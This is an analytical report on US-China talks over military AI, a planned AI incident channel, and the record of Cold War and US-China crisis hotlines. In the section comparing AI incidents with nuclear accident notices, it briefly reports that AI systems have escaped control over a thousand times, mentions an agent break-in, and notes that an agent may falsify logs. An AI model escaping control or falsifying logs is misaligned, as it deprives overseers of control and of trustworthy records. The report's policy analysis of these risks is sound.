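Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had described the American plans in a speech in New York nine days earlier, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would be a modest step towards shared standards, and it would not require either country to let the other examine its models.

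The main AI result that Bessent reported after the summit was an agreement between Trump and Xi "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as he told CNBC on 20 November. He then put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

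Those two sentences describe different promises. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, such as choosing which object on a radar screen to track, while the second covers only the start of a major operation. An officer who ordered an attack and then let AI systems choose the targets would keep the second promise but break the first. Bessent also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", so he probably meant the narrower promise.

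The Chinese account is more general. China's Foreign Ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Xi had already said in September that AI must stay under human control, so this part of the account adds little. The military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

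Many news outlets reported that Trump and Xi had made a military AI agreement, but the reports from The Straits Times, VOA and Centrum.cz all trace it to Bessent's interview. The two presidents may have agreed on the point in conversation, with Beijing preferring not to publish it. Alternatively, Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general remark by Xi about human control. There is not enough public evidence to tell which happened. Until Beijing confirms the pledge, it is safer to treat it as an American description of the meeting than as a commitment by both governments.

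Even on Bessent's account, the Shenzhen pledge is wider and vaguer than the Lima statement. It covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but neither government has explained which operations are "major" or how large a part the human must play, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Anyone can recognise a decision to use nuclear weapons, but a "major" operation is harder to identify. A naval blockade surely qualifies, while boarding a single cargo ship might not.

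Bessent also described a weaker human role. In Lima the two presidents affirmed human *control*, whereas Bessent spoke of a human being *involved*. An officer who approves an AI system's recommendation without time to check it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve the whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship shows that human involvement alone guarantees little. A chatbot's mistake led to the operation, but because people took part at every stage, it would still have complied with the pledge as Bessent described it.

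Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised a related concern with VOA. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Liao fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A promise that names those decisions and requires time to check the recommendations would address that problem better than the promise Bessent described, although each side would still need a way to verify the other's compliance.

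The pledge has some value if both presidents made it. It would give officers in either country a reason to object to a plan for fully autonomous attacks, and diplomats could use it as a starting point for a more precise agreement. It did not end the wider competition over AI. The US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips three days before the summit. In Shenzhen, according to VOA, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

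### Has the dialogue met again, and does the channel work?

The next round of the AI dialogue was reportedly scheduled for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met in Shenzhen. The September deadline may therefore have passed without a second session between He and Bessent. It is unclear whether the November round took place or what resulted from it.

The two governments could argue that the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen met the deadline. The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But China's commerce ministry had described the dialogue as one that He and Bessent would establish within the trade consultations. A conversation between presidents that covers AI among many subjects is a poor substitute for a session in which officials could work out who calls whom and about what.

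There is also no good evidence that the incident channel is operating. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise described its creation as a task for the new dialogue. Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen covered military decisions and chips but not the channel. The two governments may have exchanged contact details privately, since they would have reasons not to publish a telephone number or the names of duty officers. They would have less reason to hide that the channel was open, because companies and other agencies would need to know where to send information.

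Trump and Xi planned to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before that meeting, neither government had yet publicly shown that the incident channel promised in September was operating.

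## What have crisis hotlines between other rivals achieved?

Hotlines have helped rival governments explain particular events, such as an unexpected movement of warships, but nobody has shown that a hotline prevented a war. Governments have also used them to threaten each other, and have left them unused in the weeks before a war. An AI incident channel would have more in common with agreements that require governments to report certain kinds of events. Some of these agreements have worked for decades with little publicity.

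### How the Moscow-Washington line began

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders corresponded through their embassies. A letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, arrived at the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October, and the embassy's telegram with the translation reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, according to the notes at the head of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Allowing for the time difference, that took about half a day. Soviet diplomats in Washington had to give their messages to a telegraph runner. Ruhl quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

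The leaders began to bypass their own diplomats. On 27 October Khrushchev broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic channel was too slow (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). The next day Kennedy answered another broadcast before its official text had arrived (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House made his answer public about half an hour before the telegram left for Moscow. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

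In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested to American officials that they set up a direct line to Moscow, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis. The United States formally proposed the line in December 1962, and Moscow accepted in April 1963. The two sides signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

The hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) between the two governments, consists of three short paragraphs and a much longer annex. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The annex covered the practical side:

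- A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.
- Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the recipient.
- The two governments gave each other four sets of teleprinters, and their embassies delivered the tapes that held the encryption keys.
- Moscow paid for the cable as far as Helsinki, Washington paid for it as far as London, and they split the cost of the stretch in between.

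The negotiators did not list when the leaders should use the line. The American working paper had called such a list neither necessary nor desirable, and suggested keeping the line for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy. Neither government promised to use the line at all (Taylor and Bean, *Close Calls*, 2022). The US-China texts of September 2026 leave the same gap, and they also lack everything in the 1963 annex.

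The Moscow-Washington hotline has always carried written messages, although films usually show it as a telephone. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the early proposals were for a telephone, but the negotiators chose text because they feared that leaders speaking live might decide too quickly, lose their tempers or suffer from a bad translation. Written messages gave each leader time to think and to consult advisers.

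### The line in the 1967 war

Leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, so the war could have drawn the two superpowers into fighting each other.

The Moscow–Washington hotline did nothing to prevent the Six-Day War of 1967. The crisis began on 12 May, when Moscow gave Egypt false information about Israeli troops massing on the Syrian border. For more than three weeks, neither the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, nor President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline. They exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May, but the letters achieved nothing.

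On 5 June, a few hours after the fighting started, Kosygin sent a message over the hotline. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes it as the first substantive message since the line had opened. Only then did the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discover that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and he had to have it connected to the White House. Over six days the two sides sent 20 messages, none longer than 500 words. One was a relayed telegram between their foreign ministers.

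On 6 June Johnson complained about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war. His diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. This time Moscow asked its own ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting, learned that they had not, and dropped the accusation from its media. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so the Americans went on refuting a charge that the Soviet leaders no longer believed.

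Two days later Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy had to send forces towards a war zone where Soviet ships were also operating. Johnson used the hotline to explain these movements. Kosygin had not yet heard of the attack. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so. Of the known exchanges on the line, this one looks most like a report of an AI accident, because one government explained a sudden event before the other could misread it, and the other helped to spread the explanation.

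On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same equipment to warn that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered American warships closer to the Syrian coast, but in his written replies he made no threats and told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Miller concludes that the hotline briefly made the crisis worse. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to level-headed decisions in Washington.

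Speed also had a drawback. On the day of the ultimatum, a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch with an American diplomat to find out how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened, but the crisis was over by the time they met. If the exchange between the leaders had gone badly that morning, Moscow would have had to choose its next step without that information.

### Later uses and upgrades

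Researchers know of 11 episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War, including the one in 1967. Some of the later ones had little to do with clearing up misunderstandings. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter used the line in 1977 to try to advance arms talks and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency.

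The two governments have modernised the equipment three times. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite links, which came into service in 1978. Fax machines had replaced the teleprinters by 1986, and a computer network with email followed in 2008. The upgrades made the line more dependable in peacetime, but a nuclear exchange would still probably have destroyed it. Desmond Ball, who studied the system in 1991, judged it too fragile to help the two sides stop a nuclear war that had already begun, which was one of the uses strategists had intended for it.

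By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon (2020) argue that the hotline is valuable because of what using it signals. A leader who chooses the private line is asking the other to set suspicion aside for a while, and the other may then be more likely to believe a message that would seem doubtful coming from an embassy. They expect this to work only if both leaders think they are in a crisis, the exchange stays private, and the two don't already trust each other personally. The Soviet response to Johnson's complaint about the press fits this account, but the ultimatum of 10 June fits it much less well. Simon and Simon tested the idea on only two crises, in 1967 and 1973, and chose both from among crises that ended peacefully, so their study can't show how often the signal fails.

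### Agreements about what to report

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline agreement a first step when it was signed. Schelling complained in 1984 that few more steps had followed, but by then the superpowers had made two agreements that went further than the hotline by naming events that one side had to tell the other about.

The accidents agreement of September 1971 accompanied the plan to add satellite links to the hotline. Each side had to notify the other immediately if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, where either could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to announce in advance any test launch of a missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. The hotline was the main route for urgent messages.

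Even with these definitions, governments still had to decide whether an event was serious enough to use the hotline. In 1980 a fuel explosion destroyed an American nuclear missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw the warhead clear without detonating it. According to Taylor and Bean, experts have disagreed ever since about whether Washington should have told Moscow over the hotline. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the Soviet military did not use the hotline to check. Using it could have settled the question, but would have revealed that the Soviet warning system was unreliable.

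The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent problem. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and a collision or a misread manoeuvre could have started a fight. The agreement banned practices such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks. It also required the two navies to exchange information on collisions and other incidents through naval attachés posted in each other's capitals, and to meet every year to review them. Officers could settle most complaints without involving their political leaders. Ruhl reports that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's armed forces, has recommended such agreements as a model for managing the rivalry between China and the United States.

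In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, with staff on duty around the clock. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one, inherited from the Soviet Union, is in the defence ministry. Staff exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, so the centres are in use even when there is no crisis. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

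The centres have lost part of that work. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices the treaty required. But it said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Moscow probably made this exception partly because an unexpected launch is dangerous for both sides and announcing one in advance reveals little.

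### The duty to report a nuclear accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow told its neighbours nothing. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination that had blown in from abroad. The Soviet government did not announce an accident until that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. China signed it that year and ratified it in 1987, but did not accept its procedures for settling disputes.

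The duty to notify begins when three conditions hold. The accident must involve a civilian or military nuclear facility or activity that the convention covers, including those of private companies under a government's jurisdiction. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to do so. The release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another country. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

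A government in this position must immediately inform the countries that the release may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy and safety. It must give the time, the nature of the accident and, where appropriate, the exact place. It must then supply other details as they become available: the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the likely course of events, the kind and amount of material released, the weather, monitoring results and any steps to protect the public. A government can therefore send a first notice before it understands what went wrong. Every member must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

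The convention has no good remedy when a government does not report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country told the IAEA that it was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could have argued that the event fell below the convention's threshold. Neighbouring countries still knew that something had happened because they could measure the ruthenium themselves.

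### Lines that went dead and notices that came late

North and South Korea opened their first line in 1971. Miller writes that in calm periods they use their lines every day, for routine business and negotiations. The North has repeatedly cut them to show displeasure. It cut them in June 2020 after activists in the South sent propaganda leaflets over the border, restored contact in July 2021, and stopped answering two weeks later over a military exercise by South Korea and the United States. It resumed calls that October and stopped again in April 2023. Cutting a line is an easy way to protest, and the other side notices at once, but it removes the line when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

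India and Pakistan have one hotline between their foreign ministries and another between their directors of military operations, the generals who run each army's day-to-day operations. The generals' line has a mixed record. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later, and Pakistan demanded to know why India had not told it immediately. The line was available, and officers on both sides knew how to use it. Pakistan could see the missile on radar but did not know whether the launch was deliberate, which a prompt call could have clarified.

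The same line worked better in May 2025, after four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the afternoon of 10 May, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. President Trump said the United States had brought about the ceasefire, while India insisted the two armies had arranged it directly. Either way, the generals had a tested way to agree on a time and pass it to their troops.

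In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a secure phone line for cyber incidents between a White House official and one at Russia's Security Council. They also allowed messages about such incidents to go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and arranged for their computer emergency teams to share technical information. These links were meant to stop either side from mistaking an incident for an attack.

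In the best-known use of these links, the Obama administration warned Moscow on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, against further interference, which Washington already believed was deliberate. American officials told reporters at the time that the message had gone through the risk reduction centres, while Simon and Simon, in their 2020 study, mention reports that Obama used "the hotline". Officials saw no sign on election day that hackers had altered votes. But nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it had planned to alter any, and Russia had already hacked and leaked Democratic Party emails before the warning. The case shows that a cyber channel can deliver a warning quickly, but it is weak evidence that the warning changed anything.

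### How good is the evidence?

Governments keep most hotline messages secret and don't have to report when they use a line. Simon and Simon noted in 2017 that, of all the Cold War hotline exchanges between Moscow and Washington, only those of 1967 were readily open to researchers. Participants' assessments of the hotline are not independent. Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had helped to "alleviate the situation", but he was being polite to a rival and praising his own conduct.

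A war that never happened is also poor evidence for a hotline, because most crises end without a war anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis between two nuclear powers has a 2% chance of ending in war without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. The chance of getting through 11 crises without a war would be:

- without a hotline: 0.98¹¹ ≈ 80%
- with a hotline: 0.99¹¹ ≈ 90%

Someone who initially thought the hotline was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing could therefore raise the chance that it works only from 50% to 53% after 11 peaceful crises (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.80)). Even a hotline that halved the risk of nuclear war, which would be enormously valuable, would have almost the same record as a useless one.

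What happened within each crisis is more informative. The Liberty exchange and the end of the Soviet accusations in 1967 show that a hotline message can change what the other government does. However, the line also carried a threat, the ultimatum of 10 June. Egilsson's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their use in crises. Prestige may explain why so many hotlines exist, but the 1967 messages show that they can also be useful in a crisis.

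The arrangements in steady use tend to have a narrow scope, such as rules for ships at sea or notices of missile tests, so the people on duty seldom need a political decision before they send a message. They also tend to use standard formats, such as a launch notice that gives the date and areas, which leave less room for misunderstanding and threats. Regular traffic keeps the equipment working and gives trained staff practice with their counterparts. It also makes each message less alarming, since a leader who hears from a rival only in emergencies has reason to fear the worst.

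None of these features guarantees that a government will speak. The Korean lines had daily traffic, and the Indian and Pakistani generals' staffs were in regular contact before the missile accident of 2022, yet in both cases a government stayed silent. The features may also be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, since governments that want to avoid accidents are more willing to agree on formats and keep answering. They are therefore better seen as helping a willing government act quickly than as making an unwilling one cooperate.

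### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments own nuclear weapons, and their officers usually know first when something goes wrong with them, whereas private companies build and run most frontier AI models. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents covers private operators too, but governments license every reactor and know where each one is. An AI agent can run on rented computers in several countries, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without telling the developer or the state. Any duty for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents would therefore depend on companies first reporting to their own governments.

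Missile launches and nuclear accidents are also easier for other countries to detect than AI incidents. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and radioactive material sets off instruments in other countries. This gives a government a reason to report, since it expects others to find out anyway. Nobody has an equivalent network of sensors for AI. Australian officials, for example, learned of the Medicare break-in only when OpenAI told them.

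The contents of a nuclear accident notice show how much harder the same questions can be for an AI incident.

| A nuclear notice covers | The AI equivalent | Why it is harder to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | When the agent acted and where it was running | Copies can run in several countries at once |
| Facility | The company, the model and its task | An open-weight model may have no known operator |
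| Cause and likely course | What the agent was trying to do and whether it has stopped | The company may need weeks to work this out |
| Material released | Stolen data, passwords or model weights | The agent may have falsified the logs |
| Protective steps | Repairs to the weakness that the agent used | Details can help others to attack before the repairs are finished |

Nuclear accidents that threaten other countries are rare enough for officials to examine each one. By the CLTR's count, however, AI systems had escaped control well over a thousand times by August 2026, mostly without doing real damage. If the United States and China reported every such case to each other, the serious ones could get lost among the trivial ones. But a reporting threshold that excluded too many cases would let a company or government keep quiet about a break-in whose importance became clear only later.

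## Why have hotlines between Washington and Beijing gone unanswered?

Beijing has left American crisis calls unanswered mainly because its leaders had not yet decided what to say or wanted to show anger. The equipment works, and Chinese officials use it for routine business. Beijing also distrusts the purpose of the military lines because it thinks they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol near its coast. A civilian AI incident channel would partly avoid that objection, but Chinese officials would still need permission to speak, and Beijing could still refuse to answer when angry.

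### The existing lines and agreements

| Arrangement | Began | Whom it connects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents | Urgent conversations |
| MMCA | 1998 | Naval and air officers | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| DTL | 2008 | Defence ministers and senior commanders | Crisis and routine calls, with video since 2015 |
| Two military memoranda | 2014 | The armed forces | Notice of major activities, and rules for encounters |
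| Space line | 2015 | Satellite-tracking centres | Warnings that satellites may collide |
| Cybercrime hotline | Agreed 2015, opened 2016 | Police and security officials | Urgent questions about hacking cases |

The leaders' line dates from a 1997 agreement between Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, according to *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022). In *China*, an interview by Mishra (2024), the nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao says that a telecommunications office at the Communist Party's headquarters receives messages on this line. The same office reportedly receives messages on the defence lines and decides which military department should see them. On the space line, by contrast, American satellite trackers can send collision warnings directly to their Chinese counterparts.

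The United States formally proposed the DTL in 2004, and China signed the agreement in 2008. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014) reports that an American admiral first used the line that May, to discuss two transport planes carrying relief supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan. China's military did not agree to use the line regularly until 2011.

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) normally requires 48 hours' notice for a call, but the two defence ministries agreed on an exception in September 2015. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), either side may request a call without notice during a crisis. The other side should answer in writing within 24 hours and may suggest a different officer if the requested one is unavailable. The procedure is voluntary, and the other side may decline the call in its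 written answer.

### Four crises

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called it a mistake. Clinton telephoned Jiang, but Jiang refused to take the call for several days and suspended military contacts, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The two militaries were in close contact again by 2000.

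On the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 100 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

After the 2001 airplane incident, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, immediately tried to reach China's Foreign Ministry. He recalled in The Wire China that it was not accepting his embassy's calls. An American diplomat's account, published by the oral history archive ADST (2016), suggests that nobody was there. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Prueher needed almost half a day to find someone to talk to. Morris and Marcrum write of 24 hours without an answer. However, Tang (2009), China's foreign minister at the time, records in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that a senior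 Chinese diplomat met Prueher that same day to deliver a protest, so half a day is the better estimate.

The presidents took much longer to make contact. Michael Green, a former White House official, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed. Morris and Marcrum believe that nobody used the leaders' line, so Bush may have used other channels.

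Diplomats in Beijing settled the matter after 11 rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April, during which the Americans redrafted their letter several times. In the final version, *Ambassador Joseph W. Prueher's Letter to Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan* (Prueher, 2001), the United States told the Chinese people and the pilot's family that it was "very sorry for their loss". China treated the letter as an apology and released the crew on 12 April. Washington itself then restricted military contacts, and regular defence talks did not resume until late 2002.

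US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the top American general, Mark Milley, could not reach their Chinese counterparts after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and objected strongly to the visit. China's Foreign Ministry then cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It also suspended civilian cooperation on illegal migration, legal assistance, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change. In November 2022 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume a range of talks, but most military ones stayed frozen for another year.

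On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later the Chinese ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). Senior officers of the two countries did not speak again until December.

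RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that a quick call could have prevented the balloon from becoming a crisis. But by the time Austin tried to call, Washington had cancelled its secretary of state's visit to Beijing and shot down the balloon. An earlier call might have helped more, especially one from Beijing when its balloon first approached American airspace.

Wei received the request and refused it, which the 2015 procedure allows, although news reports often describe all these calls as "unanswered". Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing did not formally suspend the DTL in 2022 or 2023. It did cancel scheduled meetings in 2022. Cancelling meetings deprives both sides of months of practice and of counterparts they know, while refusing a call can delay an explanation by days.

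In at least one reported case, China did not answer a call from the United States. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, told Fortune that when the Americans called, "It just rang." Officials of the two countries spoke about 24 hours later. The defence secretary at the time said he had not used the Defense Telephone Link, so this call may have gone over another line. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, Haenle (2021) recalls from his time at the White House that direct talks with the Chinese military then helped to settle the incident.

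### Officers without permission to speak

Senior Chinese officers are not allowed to discuss a crisis with a foreign military until the party's civilian leaders have approved what they will say, according to Morris and Marcrum. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back when their leaders were ready but did not.

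Junior officials are also safer staying silent. Freeman and McFarland note that someone who speaks to a foreign government without approval risks being accused of working under foreign influence. Even the defence minister may have little authority. In 2024 the minister, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

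Tang's memoir, written to defend China's conduct in 2001, supports this explanation. The party leadership had set the general policy and the tactics before the Chinese diplomat met Prueher. Tang was changing planes in Nice when China's ambassador to France told him the news. Foreign Ministry officials may also have known so little about the collision that they could have told Prueher almost nothing if they had answered the phone that Sunday morning. Mulvenon writes in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that most analysts believed the Chinese military controlled what the leadership learned about the cause of the collision.

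Lack of authority explains the first half day of silence after the Hainan collision well, but it can't explain why Jiang didn't take Clinton's call after the Belgrade embassy bombing, since Jiang was China's top leader and didn't need anyone's approval to talk. It also fits the unanswered calls of 2022 poorly, because the press had reported Pelosi's plans weeks ahead and Beijing had time to prepare its officers. In 2023 Wei's ministry gave a political reason for refusing Austin's call, so somebody had made a decision by then.

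### Silence as a punishment

Beijing also uses contact to reward and punish Washington. Kan reports that Beijing suspended military exchanges after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. In 2023 a Pentagon official, Ely Ratner, accused China of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States.

Some Chinese scholars say China leaves calls unanswered on purpose. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve and put pressure on the other side. She argues that this helps prevent accidental escalation because an opponent who can't get through should become more cautious. *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2020 textbook by the Chinese armed forces, likewise advises officers to plan the channel, timing and extent of disclosures in a crisis.

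This explanation fits 1999, 2022 and 2023, when Beijing was angry about something Washington had done. It fits 2001 only in part, because Beijing negotiated through its diplomats while Jiang remained unavailable to Bush. The diplomats were talking to Prueher within a day and later met him as often as three times in one day.

The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing answers calls when it is afraid and ignores them when it sees no immediate danger of escalation. The strongest evidence for this is from autumn 2020, when Milley called to reassure Chinese commanders shortly before the US presidential election and they answered. Freeman and McFarland add that the Pentagon first learned of the Chinese fears through unofficial Track 2 contacts.

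If the theory is right, an unanswered call would be a mildly good sign. But one answered call is weak evidence for the theory, and acting on it would be risky. Morris and Marcrum quote the same textbook as recommending shows of force in a crisis and, if those fail, a small battle to prevent a larger war. A government following that advice could also stay silent while it prepared to fight.

### The Chinese case against safety lines

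Chinese officials have a more principled objection. American forces regularly gather intelligence off China's coast, while Tang told Prueher that China had never spied along America's Pacific or Atlantic coasts. He saw the collision as political, "not a technical matter", and thought better communication between pilots would not have addressed its cause. He demanded that the surveillance flights stop. When Austin sought military talks in 2021, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei replied that Washington should not ask for a hotline while increasing its forces in the region, according to Haenle.

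This is an argument about moral hazard, the economic term for people's tendency to take more risks when something protects them from the consequences. If a hotline lets Washington defuse the crisis after a collision, patrols become less risky and Washington may send more of them. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view of hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the United States and the Soviet Union could be open with each other because their forces were evenly matched. China has been the weaker side and loses more by revealing its intentions. Hu also believes that great powers always use crisis management partly to restrain their rival and protect their own freedom of action.

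The logic is sound, but its importance depends on how many more patrols a hotline would lead to. A hotline that halved the harm from each collision would increase total harm only if patrols more than doubled. Tang says the flights became more frequent in the second half of 2000, two years after the leaders' line and the MMCA began, but he does not blame either of them. Beijing could reasonably answer that it objects to the patrols themselves as well as to the collisions, so a hotline that led to more patrols would leave it worse off even if it also led to fewer crises.

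China's own conduct weakens the argument. Its navy sent intelligence ships to the waters off Hawaii during American-led exercises in 2012 and 2014, where they stayed outside the 12-mile territorial limit. It later sent intelligence ships to the waters off Guam. As China's forces operate farther from home, they need the same protection against accidents.

Beijing's objection to American patrols near China helps explain why it took years to accept the Defense Telephone Link and why the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has achieved so little. The objection applies to the 2001 collision near Hainan and the 2009 Impeccable incident. It also applies loosely to Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, which would have been less risky for Washington if Chinese generals had taken calls about it. But no such patrol caused the crisis over the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade or the one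 in 2023, when a Chinese balloon entered American airspace, so Beijing's refusals to take calls in those two cases look like punishment.

### Contacts that have lasted

The MMCA has lasted 28 years, with interruptions, and Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes it as a model for AI talks. Its results are modest. It did not prevent the Hainan collision three years after it began, and the two navies needed eight years of talks before they held their first joint search and rescue exercise. There were no meetings in 2007. Kan reports that at a 2010 meeting the Chinese side denied that accidents could happen and said any new collision would be America's fault. But the officers kept meeting, and they regularly reviewed unsafe encounters until at least 2019.

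In May 2014 China left a joint working group on cybersecurity because Washington had indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and planned regular talks and a hotline. The American security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese break-ins had dropped steeply, but that the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. If the agreement did reduce hacking for a while, the promise and the threat of sanctions behind it are more likely causes than the hotline.

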